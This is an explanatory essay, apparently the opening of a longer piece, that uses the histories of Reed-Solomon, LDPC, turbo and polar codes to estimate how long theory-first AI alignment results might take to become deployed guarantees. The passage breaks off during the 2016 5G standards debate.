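# How long mathematical theory takes to become deployed guarantees: cryptography, coding theory and differential privacy as precedents for theory-first AI alignment

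## What does it mean for a theorem to become a deployed guarantee?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose goals and behaviour match what people want. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, says the difficulty is that machine-learning systems can act as if they have goals, which their makers struggle to understand or control. Theory-first alignment research seeks definitions and proofs about AI systems' goals or behaviour before methods for building those systems. For example, ARC's researchers reject an algorithm if they can think of any plausible way it would eventually fail, so they rule out most candidates on paper. Another example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) compares the field to the theory of computation, where researchers could make progress without experiments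 once they had the right definition.

If someone found a theory of safe AI, how long would it take before real systems relied on it? Time may be short. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that if current alignment methods break down, efforts at delay will probably buy "months or years rather than decades". AI has no proved theory of safety, so the usual precedents for how long adoption takes are cryptography, which keeps messages secret and authentic; coding theory, which recovers data from noisy channels; and differential privacy, which limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person.

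### What a guarantee contains

A guarantee, in the sense these fields share, is a proved statement that a system has a property, given stated assumptions and a stated model of the threat or the noise. Sudan (2025), in *Algebra in Algorithmic Coding Theory*, gives an exact version for error correction. A sender turns a message m into a longer codeword with an encoding function E. A channel CH carries the codeword and may damage it. The receiver applies a decoding function D. The scheme corrects a fraction p of errors if

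D(CH(E(m))) = m

for every message m and every channel that alters at most a fraction p of the symbols.

The guaranteed property is that the receiver recovers the message. The noise model allows every pattern of errors within the limit p, including those an adversary chooses to do the most damage. Claude Shannon, whose 1948 paper founded the field, assumed random errors instead, and under his model the guarantee is that decoding fails only with very small probability.

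The assumptions are easier to overlook. Sudan's channel delivers exactly one symbol for each one sent, so nothing goes missing or arrives twice. Both ends must use the same code, and the receiver's machine must compute D correctly. Cryptographers usually need a stronger assumption as well, called a hardness assumption, which is the unproved belief that nobody can efficiently solve a given computational problem, such as factoring very large numbers.

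The proof concerns two functions, and it doesn't protect data from static or scratches until a machine runs those functions on the data. The proof may never lead to such a machine. Richard Hamming pointed out in 1950 that if any two codewords differ in at least d places, some decoder can correct any number of errors below d/2. Sudan notes that this decoder need not be efficient, so it could take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

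### The six steps

Six steps separate a theoretical idea from a protected user, and they tend to get stuck for different reasons.

| Step | What it supplies | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility result | A definition or proof showing that something can be done, with or without a usable method | Mathematical |
| Construction | An explicit scheme that does it | Mathematical |
| Affordable construction | A version that available machines can run quickly and cheaply enough | Computational |
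| Standard | A written specification that different makers agree to follow | Institutional |
| Correct implementation | Hardware or software that matches the specification, in conditions that match the model | Engineering |
| Default use | Protection that ordinary users get without choosing it | Commercial |

The theory-to-deployment lag is the number of years between a theoretical result and a system in use that relies on it. It can include delays of all these kinds, and something that shortens one may not shorten another. For example, a better theorem will not get manufacturers to agree on a format, and faster chips will not help if nobody has found a workable scheme. The steps also overlap in practice. One paper can supply both a possibility result and a construction, and a customer who builds both ends of a link does not need an industry standard. A lag is therefore hard to interpret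 unless its start and end points are stated.

### Reed-Solomon codes, 1960 to 1982

In 1960 Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon, then at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, published a five-page paper on error correction. According to *The Ubiquitous Reed-Solomon Codes* (Cipra, 1993), its ideas became the core of error correction in everything from hard disks to CD players. Their method treats the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and sends the polynomial's values at more points than the receiver strictly needs.

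In a toy example, a sender encodes the message (2, 3) using arithmetic modulo 7, which keeps only the remainder after division by 7. The sender forms P(x) = 2 + 3x and sends its values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 2, 5, 1 and 4. If noise turns the 1 into a 6, the receiver looks for a line that passes through at least three of the four received points. Only 2 + 3x does, because any other line crosses it at most once and so matches at most one undamaged value plus the damaged one.

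The guarantee covers only one error, and with two the scheme fails. If 2, 5, 1, 4 arrives as 2, 5, 4, 5, the line 2 + x fits three of the points, so a receiver who follows the rule correctly reads the message as (2, 1) and gets no warning.

In the general case, the message has k symbols and the sender transmits n values. Two different polynomials of degree below k can agree at no more than k − 1 points, because their difference has at most k − 1 zeros. Any two Reed-Solomon codewords therefore differ in at least n − k + 1 places, and the receiver can correct up to (n − k)/2 errors. No code with the same n and k can guarantee more differences between codewords. There are fewer possible patterns for the first k − 1 symbols than there are codewords, so two codewords must share a pattern, and those two differ in at most n − k + 1 places.

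Reed-Solomon codes can use bytes as symbols. In Cipra's example, a 251-byte message is sent as 256 bytes and can be recovered even if any two of them are wrong. Repeating every byte five times would give the same protection but take 1,255 bytes.

That one paper contained both the possibility result and the construction, but it lacked a fast way to decode. Trying every candidate line is fine for a toy code, but in a code with 255 bytes to a block, of which up to 16 may be wrong, there are about 10^25 ways to choose the 16 suspect positions. Practical decoders were developed over the following decade, and Costello and Forney (2006) date the main ones in *Channel Coding*. By 1960 Wesley Peterson already had an algorithm for the wider family to which these codes belong. The number of operations it needs grows roughly as d³, where d is the smallest number of places in which two codewords differ.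 In 1968 Elwyn Berlekamp reduced that to about d². James Massey then reinterpreted Berlekamp's procedure as a search for the shortest shift register (a simple circuit) that could generate a given sequence, and the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm became the standard decoder for the next ten years. For the 255-byte code d is 33, so Berlekamp's improvement reduces the work by a factor of about 33, ignoring constants.

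Even so, the algorithm needed hardware to run on. Robert McEliece, a coding theorist at Caltech, told Cipra that nobody knew whether the 1960 scheme was practical, and that "in 1960 it probably wasn't". Pessimism lasted well after Berlekamp's result. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. Irwin Jacobs stood up with an integrated circuit in his hand and said it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney think both men had a point, since other kinds of code did overtake the algebraic ones, but Jacobs was plainly right about hardware. They estimate that the technology of 2006 was about a million times faster than that of 1971.

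The first major application came in 1977, 17 years after the paper, when the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used that same 255-byte code, with 223 bytes of data in each block, for the Voyager mission to the outer planets. Special-purpose decoding hardware ran at up to about one million bits per second. This was a working system that relied on the theorem, but its customer was very unusual. A single space agency controlled both the transmitter and the receiver, and it had strong reasons to spend money on recovering every bit it could.

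Error-correcting codes were harder to deploy in a consumer product, the compact disc. Hans Peek, who managed a Philips research department that worked on the disc, describes its development in *The Emergence of the Compact Disc* (2010). When the project began in 1974, he and his colleague L. Vries wanted a digital recording because it could carry an error-correcting code. The audio division had little capacity to develop digital equipment and expected a digital player to cost too much, so Philips built an analogue one. By the end of 1975 it was clear that flaws on the disc caused audible clicks. The team then tried a digital format without an error-correcting code, which also produced clicks. The engineers already knew about error-correcting codes, and decoding algorithms had been published years earlier, but the expected price and difficulty of a digital player kept a code out of the first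 two designs.

To choose a code, the engineers needed a model of the noise, ideally based on errors in mass-produced discs, but none existed yet. Early measurements showed mostly errors of one to three bits, with an occasional burst of up to about 200. The prototype that Philips presented to journalists in March 1979 used a convolutional code instead of a Reed-Solomon code. It added check bits to a continuous stream, one for every two bits of music, and could repair bursts of up to 210 bits.

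Reed-Solomon codes entered at the standards stage. The Philips board had insisted in 1977 on a single world standard, because television and video cassettes had each split into three incompatible ones. Philips found a partner in Sony, and engineers from the two firms met six times between August 1979 and June 1980. They brought different proposals, and error correction was one of the two issues that took longest to settle. They ended with the cross-interleaved Reed-Solomon code, or CIRC, which Peek says outperformed what either company had first proposed. Peek is not a neutral witness, but the figures support him at least in the comparison with the Philips prototype, where the negotiated code gave a stronger guarantee with less overhead. CIRC needs one check byte for every three bytes of music, and lecture notes for the University of Victoria's *Error Control Coding* give its longest correctable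 burst as 4,000 bits, or 2.5 millimetres of track.

CIRC combines two short codes, one turning 24 bytes into 28 and the other turning 28 into 32. Each can correct two wrong bytes in a block. A scratch damages many neighbouring bytes on the disc, so the encoder puts neighbouring bytes in different blocks, leaving only a few errors in each. Working in bytes also helps, because a byte counts as one error however many of its bits are wrong. Le Goff's example in *Practical Error-Correcting Codes* is a code that corrects eight wrong bytes in 255. It can repair 64 wrong bits if they fall within eight bytes, but not nine wrong bits in nine different bytes. The theorem guarantees correction only up to a fixed number of wrong bytes, so the engineers had to lay out the disc to keep real damage within that limit.

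They also had to decide what a player should do when damage exceeded the limit. The Philips prototype detected most such cases and hid them. It filled in a lost sample from its two neighbours or faded the sound out and back in, which listeners do not notice if the gap is under 10 milliseconds. In February 1979 audio experts at the record company PolyGram compared the prototype with the original master tapes and could not hear a difference. During the test, Peek noticed that the prototype was muting the sound often. The result that impressed the experts therefore depended on facts about human hearing that no coding theorem covers, as well as on the code. The joint standard strengthened the code and kept concealment as a separate stage after it.

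CD players and discs went on sale in 1982, 22 years after the 1960 paper and 14 years after Berlekamp's decoder became available. Error correction was part of the format, so every buyer got it, though most had probably never heard of it. It mattered in ordinary use because fingerprints cause 43% of disc errors, according to the University of Victoria notes. Customers could also hear when it was missing, which was a commercial advantage that other kinds of protection may lack.

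The next cases were delayed at other steps. They include codes that approach Shannon's limit (the highest rate at which data can cross a noisy channel with arbitrarily few errors), polar codes in 5G, public-key cryptography on the web, zero-knowledge proofs (which convince a verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing else), fully homomorphic encryption (which allows computation on data without decrypting it), and differential privacy in the United States census. Each has a dated theoretical result and a dated deployment, so we can count the years between them. Choosing cases this way leaves out theories that never reached a user, so the measured lags will probably be shorter than we should expect for a new theory.

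## Why did codes that approach Shannon's limit take almost fifty years?

The Reed-Solomon code on a compact disc adds one check byte for every three bytes of music. In 1948 Shannon had worked out how small this overhead can be. He proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate for reliable communication, its capacity, and that some codes come as close to it as anyone wants. Nobody demonstrated a practical code near that limit until 1993. Researchers then found that Robert Gallager, an MIT student, had described codes at least as good in his 1960 doctoral thesis.

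### Capacity and the random-code proof

Take a channel that flips each bit with probability f, independently of the others. Its capacity, in bits per use, is

C = 1 − H(f), where H(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)).

H(f) measures how uncertain the receiver is about whether a given bit flipped. At f = 0.11 the two terms are 0.35 and 0.15, so H is 0.5 and capacity is half a bit per use. To deliver 1,000 bits reliably, a sender has to transmit about 2,000.

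A counting argument explains Shannon's limit. If noise flips about 220 of 2,000 transmitted bits, there are roughly 2^1000 likely patterns of flips. The receiver could see any of 2^2000 strings. For the receiver to tell codewords apart, each one needs its own set of roughly 2^1000 likely received strings, so there is room for only about 2^1000 codewords, enough to encode 1,000 bits of data.

Shannon also showed that codes can get close to this ceiling, by choosing the codewords at random. Suppose the sender encodes 800 data bits in a block of 2,000. The receiver looks for a codeword that a likely pattern of flips would turn into the string that arrived. A wrong codeword is a random string, so its chance of passing that test is about 2^1000/2^2000, or 2^−1000. There are 2^800 codewords, so the chance that any wrong one passes is about 2^−200. The number of flips varies from block to block,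 but the variation shrinks relative to block length as blocks get longer, so the error rate falls towards zero for any rate below capacity. Since that holds on average over all random codes, good codes must exist, and nearly all random codes are good.

Shannon's theorem proves that codes approaching the limit exist, but it doesn't identify one. A randomly chosen code has no structure to help the receiver, who would have to compare the received string with about 10^240 codewords. In *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, Gallager (1963) imagined an engineer replying to the theorem, "Splendid, but how does one build encoders and decoders that behave in this way". Peter Elias, his thesis supervisor, had solved the encoding half in 1955 by showing that codes made of simple parity checks do as well on average as fully random ones, but decoding remained hard.

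In 1970 David Forney, then at the coding company Codex, wrote in *Coding and its application in space communications* that coding theorists had a folk theorem: "All codes are good, except those we can think of." He also attributed the slow start to the noise on telephone lines and radio links, which came in bursts, whereas Shannon's proof assumed that noise affects each symbol independently. On one channel he mentions, most errors came from a noisy Coke machine near the receiver. Space was the exception, because the noise between a probe and the Earth matched the theorists' favourite model almost perfectly. Coding could save 8 to 11 decibels there, a factor of 6 to 12 in transmitter power, and a single decibel often cost millions of dollars.

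### Low-density parity-check codes

A parity check is a rule that a certain group of bits must contain an even number of 1s. A codeword is any string of bits that satisfies every check. *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager, 1962) describes codes, known as LDPC codes, in which each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks. In a matrix with a row for each check, a column for each bit and a 1 wherever the check covers the bit, nearly every entry is 0.

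His example has 20 bits and 15 checks, with four bits in each check and each bit in three checks. Bit 1 belongs to check 1 (bits 1, 2, 3 and 4), check 6 (bits 1, 5, 9 and 13) and check 11 (bits 1, 6, 12 and 18). Suppose the sender transmits twenty 0s, which satisfies every check, over a channel that flips 10% of bits, and noise changes bit 1 to a 1. Checks 1, 6 and 11 now fail and the other twelve hold. Bit 1 is in all three failed checks and no other bit is in more than one, so a simple decoder flips bit 1 and finishes.

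Gallager's better decoder works with probabilities, a procedure now called message passing. On this example it runs as follows.

1. The decoder starts from the channel. Bit 1 arrived as a 1, so the odds that it was sent as a 0 are 1 to 9. For every other bit they are 9 to 1.
2. For each check on bit 1, the decoder works out the chance that the other three bits contain an even number of 1s, in which case bit 1 must be 0. Each of those bits has a 10% chance of being a 1, and the chance of an even number is (1 + 0.8³)/2 = 0.756. Each check therefore gives odds of 0.756 to 0.244, or about 3.1 to 1, in favour of a 0.
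3. The decoder multiplies the odds. Three checks give about 30 to 1, and the channel's 1 to 9 brings that down to 3.3 to 1. Bit 1 was probably a 0, with a probability of 77%, so the decoder changes it.
4. The same sum leaves bit 2 alone. Check 1 now counts against it by a factor of 3.1, but its other two checks each count for it by the same factor, and the odds for a 0 rise from 9 to 1 to about 28 to 1.

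All fifteen checks now hold, so the decoder stops. With more errors, it would run the checks again with the new probabilities, so that bits it has settled help to settle their neighbours. When it sends a bit's probability to a check, it leaves out whatever came from that check, because otherwise it would count the same evidence twice. Forney compared this effect to "a rumor mill" in a 2010 interview with MIT News.

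Approaching Shannon's limit requires long blocks, so the matrix was made sparse to keep the work per bit in each round independent of the code's length.

### What Gallager proved and what he simulated

The calculation above is exact only while the chains of checks leading out from a bit do not loop back. In a code where each bit is in three checks and each check covers six bits, a bit has 15 others one step away, 150 two steps away and 1,500 three steps away. Gallager's main test code had only 504 bits, so loops had to appear by the third round of decoding, which usually took 9 to 19 rounds. He assumed that the loops had a minor effect. His simulations supported this assumption, but his proofs could not cover the decoder as he ran it.

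What he could prove concerned either an ideal decoder, which nobody could build, or a weakened version of his own. The gap is easiest to see in the share of flipped bits that a half-rate code of this pattern can handle when the blocks are very long:

| Basis of the figure | Share of flipped bits |
|---|---|
| Shannon's limit for any half-rate code | 11% |
| Gallager's numerical calculation for his decoder | 7% |
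| The "cutoff rate", then a supposed ceiling for practical decoders | 4.5% |
| Gallager's proof for a simplified decoder | 4% |
| Guaranteed correction, from the minimum distance between codewords | about 1% |

The cutoff rate is the rate above which sequential decoding, a leading method at the time, needs infinite computation on average. Many researchers suspected that no simple decoder could work above it. Gallager noted that his 7% result disproved this.

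Gallager generated a 504-bit code on an IBM 7090 computer and tested it on 1,000 blocks with 32 errors in each. The decoder corrected 974 of the blocks. The minimum distance of a typical code of that kind and length guarantees the correction of only about five errors per block.

Gallager also simulated a channel that delivers a noisy voltage instead of a clean bit. Rounding each voltage to a 0 or a 1 before decoding lowers the channel's capacity from 0.5 to 0.37 bits per symbol. His code ran at 0.4, too high a rate for any decoder to be reliable after rounding, and his decoder decoded 11 of 13 blocks correctly. That is a very small sample, and he wrote that limited computer time had forced him to test only conditions with frequent failures.

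### Why nobody used them

Historians usually attribute the delay to the computation required. MIT News attributes the neglect of Gallager's codes to a decoding process too complicated for the technology of the 1960s, and Newcastle University's *EEE8099 EEE8104 Part 6 Block Codes* (2023) cites the computing demands of the simulations. Gallager's figures support both explanations for 1962. An IBM 7090 mainframe took about 0.1 seconds per decoding round on a block of about 500 bits, so recovering 252 bits of data in 9 to 19 rounds took one or two seconds, a rate of between 130 and 280 bits per second. Checking an error rate of one block in 10,000 takes perhaps 100,000 blocks, or more than a day of machine time.

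It is harder to judge whether the hardware of the 1970s could have handled LDPC codes. Gallager had sketched a parallel decoder whose size grew only in proportion to the block length, and he had found that six-bit numbers were precise enough for it. In about 1969 the company Linkabit built a decoder for a rival kind of code that filled a rack and ran at two million bits per second, and by about 1975 it had a chip. Linkabit's decoder used a method that Andrew Viterbi published in 1967. It tracked 64 possible states and needed roughly 200 additions and comparisons per data bit. In *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, MacKay and Neal (1996) count about 800 operations per data bit for LDPC codes, and four times the arithmetic would not have deterred a space agency.

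Memory was the worse problem. A message-passing decoder stores at least one number for every 1 in the matrix. At six bits each, that is about 9,000 bits for Gallager's 504-bit code and 360,000 bits for a 20,000-bit code. By comparison, the circuit Jacobs held up at the 1971 workshop was perhaps a four-bit shift register, according to Costello and Forney. Elwyn Berlekamp, Gallager's second doctoral student, wrote in a 2005 note that the advantages of LDPC codes become decisive only at very long block lengths, and that a decade or two earlier engineers had thought the memory too expensive. So 1970s engineers could probably have run a short LDPC code on a slow link, but it would have had little advantage. The long codes that would have justified switching to LDPC codes were impractical for most users.

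This defence gets weaker every year after that. If computers became a million times faster between 1971 and 2006, steady growth would have made them a thousand times faster by about 1988, when a simulation that took a day in 1971 would have taken a minute and a half. Costello and Forney find the neglect easy to understand in the 1960s and 1970s and hard to explain after that. MacKay and Neal are less forgiving, and end their paper by remarking that "we could think of them, and decode them, thirty-five years ago". That is true of a 504-bit code on a mainframe, but their own best codes were up to 130 times longer.

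One reason is that other codes were good enough to sell. Gallager's book listed three rival schemes as extremely promising. One of them, sequential decoding, had already carried about 7,500 bits per second over a telephone circuit that otherwise carried 1,200 or 2,400. Codex, founded in 1962 around codes by Gallager and James Massey, sold hundreds of Massey's simpler decoders but never seriously considered building Gallager's. Voyager used a concatenated code, which wraps one code inside another, and Gallager later suggested to MacKay and Neal that people had perhaps assumed such codes were better in practice.

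Lack of readers explains much less of the delay. GlobalSpec's *Turbo Coding for Satellite and Wireless Communications* describes the subject as unknown to information theorists apart from a few references. But Gallager published his work in the field's main journal and then as an MIT Press book, and the article was reprinted in 1974 in a volume of key papers that Berlekamp edited, according to the Marconi Society's *Robert G. Gallager*. Experts knew the work, but Berlekamp (2005) recalls that nobody at MIT favoured further research on the codes, "because they were felt to be relatively well understood but impractical". Gallager had partly encouraged this himself by predicting in his book that further mathematical analysis would "probably be fruitless". He asked for experiments instead, at a time when few people could afford to run them.

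Mistaken beliefs then kept researchers from reopening the question. MacKay's *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices* (1999) describes a widespread view that almost any random code is good but that a code with enough structure to decode is likely to be bad. Many people also kept treating the cutoff rate as the practical limit for all codes, although Gallager had published his counterexample in 1962. The algebraic school, which dominated the textbooks, judged codes by their minimum distance. By that measure Gallager's half-rate code was much worse than a typical random one, because its codewords could differ in as little as 2.3% of their bits instead of 11%. Minimum distance suited Reed-Solomon codes on a scratched disc but was a poor guide to performance near capacity, which depends on how often the decoder fails on typical noise.

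The clearest missed chance came in 1981, when Michael Tanner drew the codes as graphs, with bits on one side, checks on the other and a line wherever a check covers a bit. He generalised Gallager's construction and wrote the decoding procedure in a general form. He also pointed out that the procedure's many small, identical steps would suit large-scale integrated circuits, and that such codes "may well compete with current convolutional techniques". This was a timely answer to the objection about cost, but it too was largely forgotten. Karplus and Krit put one of Tanner's designs on a chip in 1991, MacKay reports in *Gallager Codes*, but its blocks were only 73 bits long. I think two of these causes mattered most, one after the other. Cost was a good reason to drop the codes in the 1960s, and later people were satisfied with rival codes, so almost nobody recalculated when the cost fell.

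### Turbo codes and the rediscovery

The people who reopened the question came from outside coding theory. Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design in Brittany, was working out how to implement an existing decoder on a chip when he came across a remark that such a decoder amplifies the signal relative to the noise. He wondered what would happen if he fed the output back into the decoder. In 1993 he, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented the result, turbo codes, at a conference in Geneva.

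A turbo encoder runs the message through one simple encoder and a shuffled copy through a second. The receiver has a decoder for each encoder's output. The two decoders exchange probabilities for each bit over many rounds, and each leaves out what it just received from the other, much as Gallager's decoder does. With blocks of about 65,000 bits and an error rate of one bit in 100,000, the code came within 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, which means it needed about 17% more power than the theoretical minimum. NASA's standard code needed 1.6 decibels more than the turbo code, or about 45% more power, for roughly the same decoding effort.

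The inventors had worked largely by trial and error and could not formally explain why the codes did so well. Many coding theorists assumed that the inventors had made a 3-decibel error. Other laboratories confirmed the result within a year, and the theory came later.

Soon after, MacKay and Neal generalised sparse codes they had been developing and realised that they had accidentally reinvented Gallager's LDPC codes and his decoder. In a 1996 paper, they tested codes built from random sparse matrices, with blocks of roughly 13,000 to 65,000 bits, and reported performance "almost as close to the Shannon limit as that of Turbo codes". Later calculations showed that half-rate codes of their basic pattern, with three checks on every bit, cannot work closer than about 1 decibel from the limit however long the blocks are, so theirs must have been slightly further away. Their decoder detected and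 reported every error it made, which would let a receiver ask for the block again.

MacKay then proved that sparse codes can reach capacity if the number of checks per bit may grow, though only with an ideal decoder. Researchers closed the remaining one-decibel gap by varying the number of checks from bit to bit. Michael Luby and colleagues put some bits in many checks and others in only two or three. The decoder settles the well-checked bits early and uses them to work out the rest.

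To find the best mixture, researchers needed density evolution, a method that Tom Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke developed. It tracks the whole probability distribution of the messages from round to round, assuming there are no loops, and finds the noise level at which errors stop dying out. Gallager had done a rough version of this calculation in 1962 to get his 7%. Researchers could now run the full calculation thousands of times, adjusting the mixture after each run.

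In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues used it to design a code with a theoretical threshold 0.0045 decibels from the limit, or about 0.1% more power than the minimum, assuming blocks of unlimited length. They simulated another code with blocks of ten million bits and measured a gap of 0.04 decibels. Costello and Forney remark that the only change needed to Gallager's codes was the uneven mixture.

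### Satellite television, Wi-Fi and 5G

Turbo codes had a head start over LDPC codes, and by 2006 they were in third-generation mobile phones and deep-space links. But France Télécom held patents on them. Any patent on Gallager's idea would have expired long before, and manufacturers adopted LDPC codes partly to get similar performance without a licence.

In 2003 the consortium that writes Europe's digital television standards chose an LDPC code for its second satellite standard, DVB-S2, which came out in 2005. That was 45 years after Gallager's thesis and nine years after MacKay and Neal's paper, which rediscovered the codes. DVB-S2's normal blocks are 64,800 bits long, but broadcast viewers do not notice the delay of waiting for one. Ten-gigabit Ethernet over copper cable adopted LDPC codes in 2006. The Wi-Fi standard 802.11n included them in 2009 as an option alongside an older code, so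 routers did not have to support them. In 2016 the standards body for mobile networks chose LDPC codes for 5G data channels and polar codes for the control channels.

Gallager's published codes remained free for anyone to use, but researchers had patented improvements that made them more convenient. One was a family called repeat-accumulate codes, which are easier to encode than general LDPC codes, where the work grows with the square of the block length. The California Institute of Technology sued the satellite company Hughes over patents in this area, and in 2014 MacKay gave evidence for Hughes in a review of them. His statement, *Exhibit 1060 MacKay Declaration*, credits Gallager with the first description of LDPC codes between 1960 and 1963.

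Getting close to Shannon's limit also mattered less in many products than the research literature suggested. Berlekamp wrote in 2005 that most communication and memory systems, including new ones, still used older codes such as Reed-Solomon, because designers also care about delay, block length and how much of the channel goes to check bits. He accepted the performance claims for turbo and LDPC codes but thought people often exaggerated their impact. Reed-Solomon, which dates from 1960, was still a sensible choice for a disc drive that uses very little of its space for check bits.

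## How did polar codes get from a proof to the 5G standard in under ten years?

Polar codes were chosen for 5G a little over eight years after they were introduced, whereas LDPC codes took 45 years to enter a television standard. Erdal Arıkan, of Bilkent University in Ankara, released the paper introducing polar codes in July 2008. In November 2016 the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the standards for mobile networks, chose them for 5G's control channels, which carry the short messages that tell a phone when and how to send or receive data. Commercial 5G service began in 2019, about eleven years after the paper.

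### Turning one mediocre channel into good and bad ones

In *Channel polarization*, Arıkan (2008) set out to find an explicit code that provably reaches capacity and can be encoded and decoded with little computation. This problem had been open for sixty years, since Shannon's proof.

A channel that erases each bit with probability 0.5, where the receiver can see which bits are missing, has a capacity of half a bit per use. The sender has two bits, u1 and u2, and two uses of the channel. It transmits u1 ⊕ u2 and then u2, where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ.

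Combining two identical channel uses makes one bit, u1, harder to recover and the other, u2, easier. The receiver decodes u1 first, which requires both transmissions. Both arrive only a quarter of the time, so u1 has an erasure rate of 0.75. Once the receiver has u1, it can recover u2 from either transmission. It loses u2 only if both are erased, so u2 has an erasure rate of 0.25.

In general, an erasure rate of ε splits into 2ε − ε² and ε². If the sender combines two of these pairs in the same way, the 0.75 positions split into 0.9375 and 0.5625, and the 0.25 positions into 0.4375 and 0.0625. The four transmitted bits are now u1 ⊕ u2 ⊕ u3 ⊕ u4, u3 ⊕ u4, u2 ⊕ u4 and u4. The receiver needs all four transmissions to find u1, and it gets them one time in sixteen, so the erasure rate for u1 is 0.9375. Once it has the first three bits, it can find u4 from any single transmission, so it misses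 u4 only when all four are erased, which gives a rate of one in sixteen, or 0.0625.

Further doublings push more of the positions towards the extremes:

| Channel uses | Erasure rate below 1% | In between | Erasure rate above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 64 | 15 | 34 | 15 |
| Limit | half | almost none | half |

The sender puts data in the good positions and "freezes" the bad ones by filling them with bits the receiver knows in advance, usually zeros.

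The last row can be explained by following one position as a coin toss at each doubling decides whether it takes the worse or the better branch. Its erasure rate ε goes up or down by ε(1 − ε) with equal probability, so its average stays at 0.5. A quantity that stays between 0 and 1 and has no average drift must eventually settle, and this one can settle only where the step size is zero, at ε = 0 or ε = 1. Since the average is still 0.5, half the positions must end up near 0. The sender can use those positions to transmit at any rate below the channel's capacity of half a bit per use.

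Arıkan proved a version of this for every memoryless channel with two input symbols. His codes reach the best rate possible when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, and for symmetric channels that rate is Shannon's capacity. He also proved that the chance of decoding failure falls at least as fast as N^(−1/4), where N is the block length, and that encoding and decoding each take on the order of N log N operations. MacKay's earlier capacity proof for sparse codes assumed an ideal decoder, but Arıkan's covered a decoder that people could build.

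Arıkan had no efficient exact method for finding the good positions on channels other than the erasure channel, and he suggested estimating them statistically. Six months later, *Performance and Construction of Polar Codes on Symmetric Binary-Input Memoryless Channels* (Mori, 2009) gave a method based on density evolution, a technique from work on LDPC codes. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to block length.

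### Why the first decoder did poorly

Arıkan's decoder, successive cancellation, decides the bits one at a time, in order, and never revises a decision, so one early mistake can corrupt all the later ones. It also treats frozen bits it has not yet reached as random, although the receiver knows their values. These weaknesses matter at the block lengths engineers use, though not when blocks are long enough.

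On the erasure channel, the shortfall can be large. Suppose the sender puts 16 data bits on the best 16 of 64 positions, which is only half of capacity. By the recursion above, successive cancellation fails to recover the whole block between 1.4% and 2.7% of the time. Shannon's random codes are impractical to build, but one of the same size with an ideal decoder would fail less than 0.07% of the time on average, at least twenty times less often.

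In *List Decoding of Polar Codes*, Tal and Vardy (2012) asked whether the decoder or the code was responsible for polar codes' poor performance. Their decoder postpones decisions by trying both values of each data bit, which doubles the number of candidate messages, and then keeping only the L most likely. In simulations of a code with 2,048 bits per block, half of them data, even moderate values of L brought the results very close to those of an ideal decoder, so successive cancellation had been losing performance. But the results still fell short of good LDPC codes, and Tal and Vardy concluded that the polar codes themselves were also weak.

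Tal and Vardy noticed that when the list decoder chose the wrong message, the right one was usually still on its list. They therefore had the sender include a 16-bit checksum of the data, and the decoder threw out every candidate whose checksum did not match. With a list of 32 candidates, their code performed about as well as the slightly longer LDPC code in the WiMAX wireless broadband standard. They acknowledged that better LDPC codes existed at 2,048 bits, but believed that at 1,024 bits theirs was slightly better than any previously known code, for a target of one failed block in 10,000.

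*An Adaptive Successive Cancellation List Decoder for Polar Codes* (2012) explains why adding such a short checksum helps. In the plain 2,048-bit code, some codewords differ in only 16 places. Five of the six checksums tested in the paper ruled out every codeword at distance 16 or 24, which doubled the minimum distance to 32.

Tal and Vardy also made the decoder fast enough to be practical. A straightforward version copies whole candidate messages, and its running time grows as L times N², where L is the number of candidates and N is the code length. By sharing data between candidates, they reduced this to L times N log N, which is nearly 200 times faster at 2,048 bits, ignoring constants. By 2012, four years after Arıkan's paper, polar codes had a construction, a competitive error rate and a manageable decoding time, but no product used them.

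### The 3GPP decision of 2016

3GPP was then designing 5G from scratch, including its error correction. Fourth-generation phones used turbo codes for data and convolutional codes for control messages, and 5G was supposed to reach peak speeds of 20 gigabits per second, beyond what existing turbo decoders could deliver. At the August 2016 meeting in Gothenburg the companies divided over which code should carry mobile broadband data:

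| Preferred code for data | Supporters included |
|---|---|
| LDPC | Qualcomm, Nokia, Samsung, Intel, MediaTek, ZTE, Verizon, KT, KDDI, Xiaomi, Oppo |
| Turbo, with LDPC for the highest speeds | Ericsson, LG, CATT, NEC, Orange |
| Polar | Huawei and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon, China Mobile, China Unicom, Spreadtrum, Deutsche Telekom, Telecom Italia, Vodafone |

Three Chinese manufacturers backed LDPC and three large European operators backed polar codes, so the list doesn't fit well with the idea of a contest between China and the West.

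AccelerComm's *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) reproduces the chairman's conclusion that the choice would be made at the next meeting, in Lisbon on 10–14 October. Two days before the meeting opened, Huawei (2016) announced a field trial in which polar codes carried 27 gigabits per second, and claimed that they could serve all three of 5G's main uses. The trial is evidence that a polar decoder could keep up with a very fast link, but weak evidence that polar codes were better than LDPC, since the speed of a radio link depends heavily on how much spectrum it uses.

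The case against polar codes was mostly about hardware. *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), a proposal from Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC, Sony, the Southampton decoder company AccelerComm and others, favoured combining LDPC and turbo codes. It quoted an observation that the meeting had already agreed, that polar codes could be implemented but "there are currently no commercial implementations". LDPC chips already ran at several gigabits per second, although the companies had doubts about how flexibly those chips could handle different block sizes. Researchers had evidently designed many polar decoders, since another AccelerComm paper, *On the maturity of polar decoders* (2016), surveyed more than 150 hardware implementations.

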